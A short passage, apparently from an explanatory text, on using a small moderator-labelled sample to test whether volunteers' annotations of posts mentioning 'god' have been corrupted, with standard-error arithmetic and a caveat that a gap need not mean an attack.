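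A small set of trusted labels would help with the word-based checks. If moderators labelled 100 randomly chosen "god" posts and called 30 of them negative, the gap from the 47.5% in the volunteers' annotations would be about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. At a corrupted share of 10%, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the moderators would have to label several hundred posts to be reasonably sure of it. A gap would still not prove an attack, since the volunteers may honestly dislike religious posts more than the moderators do.
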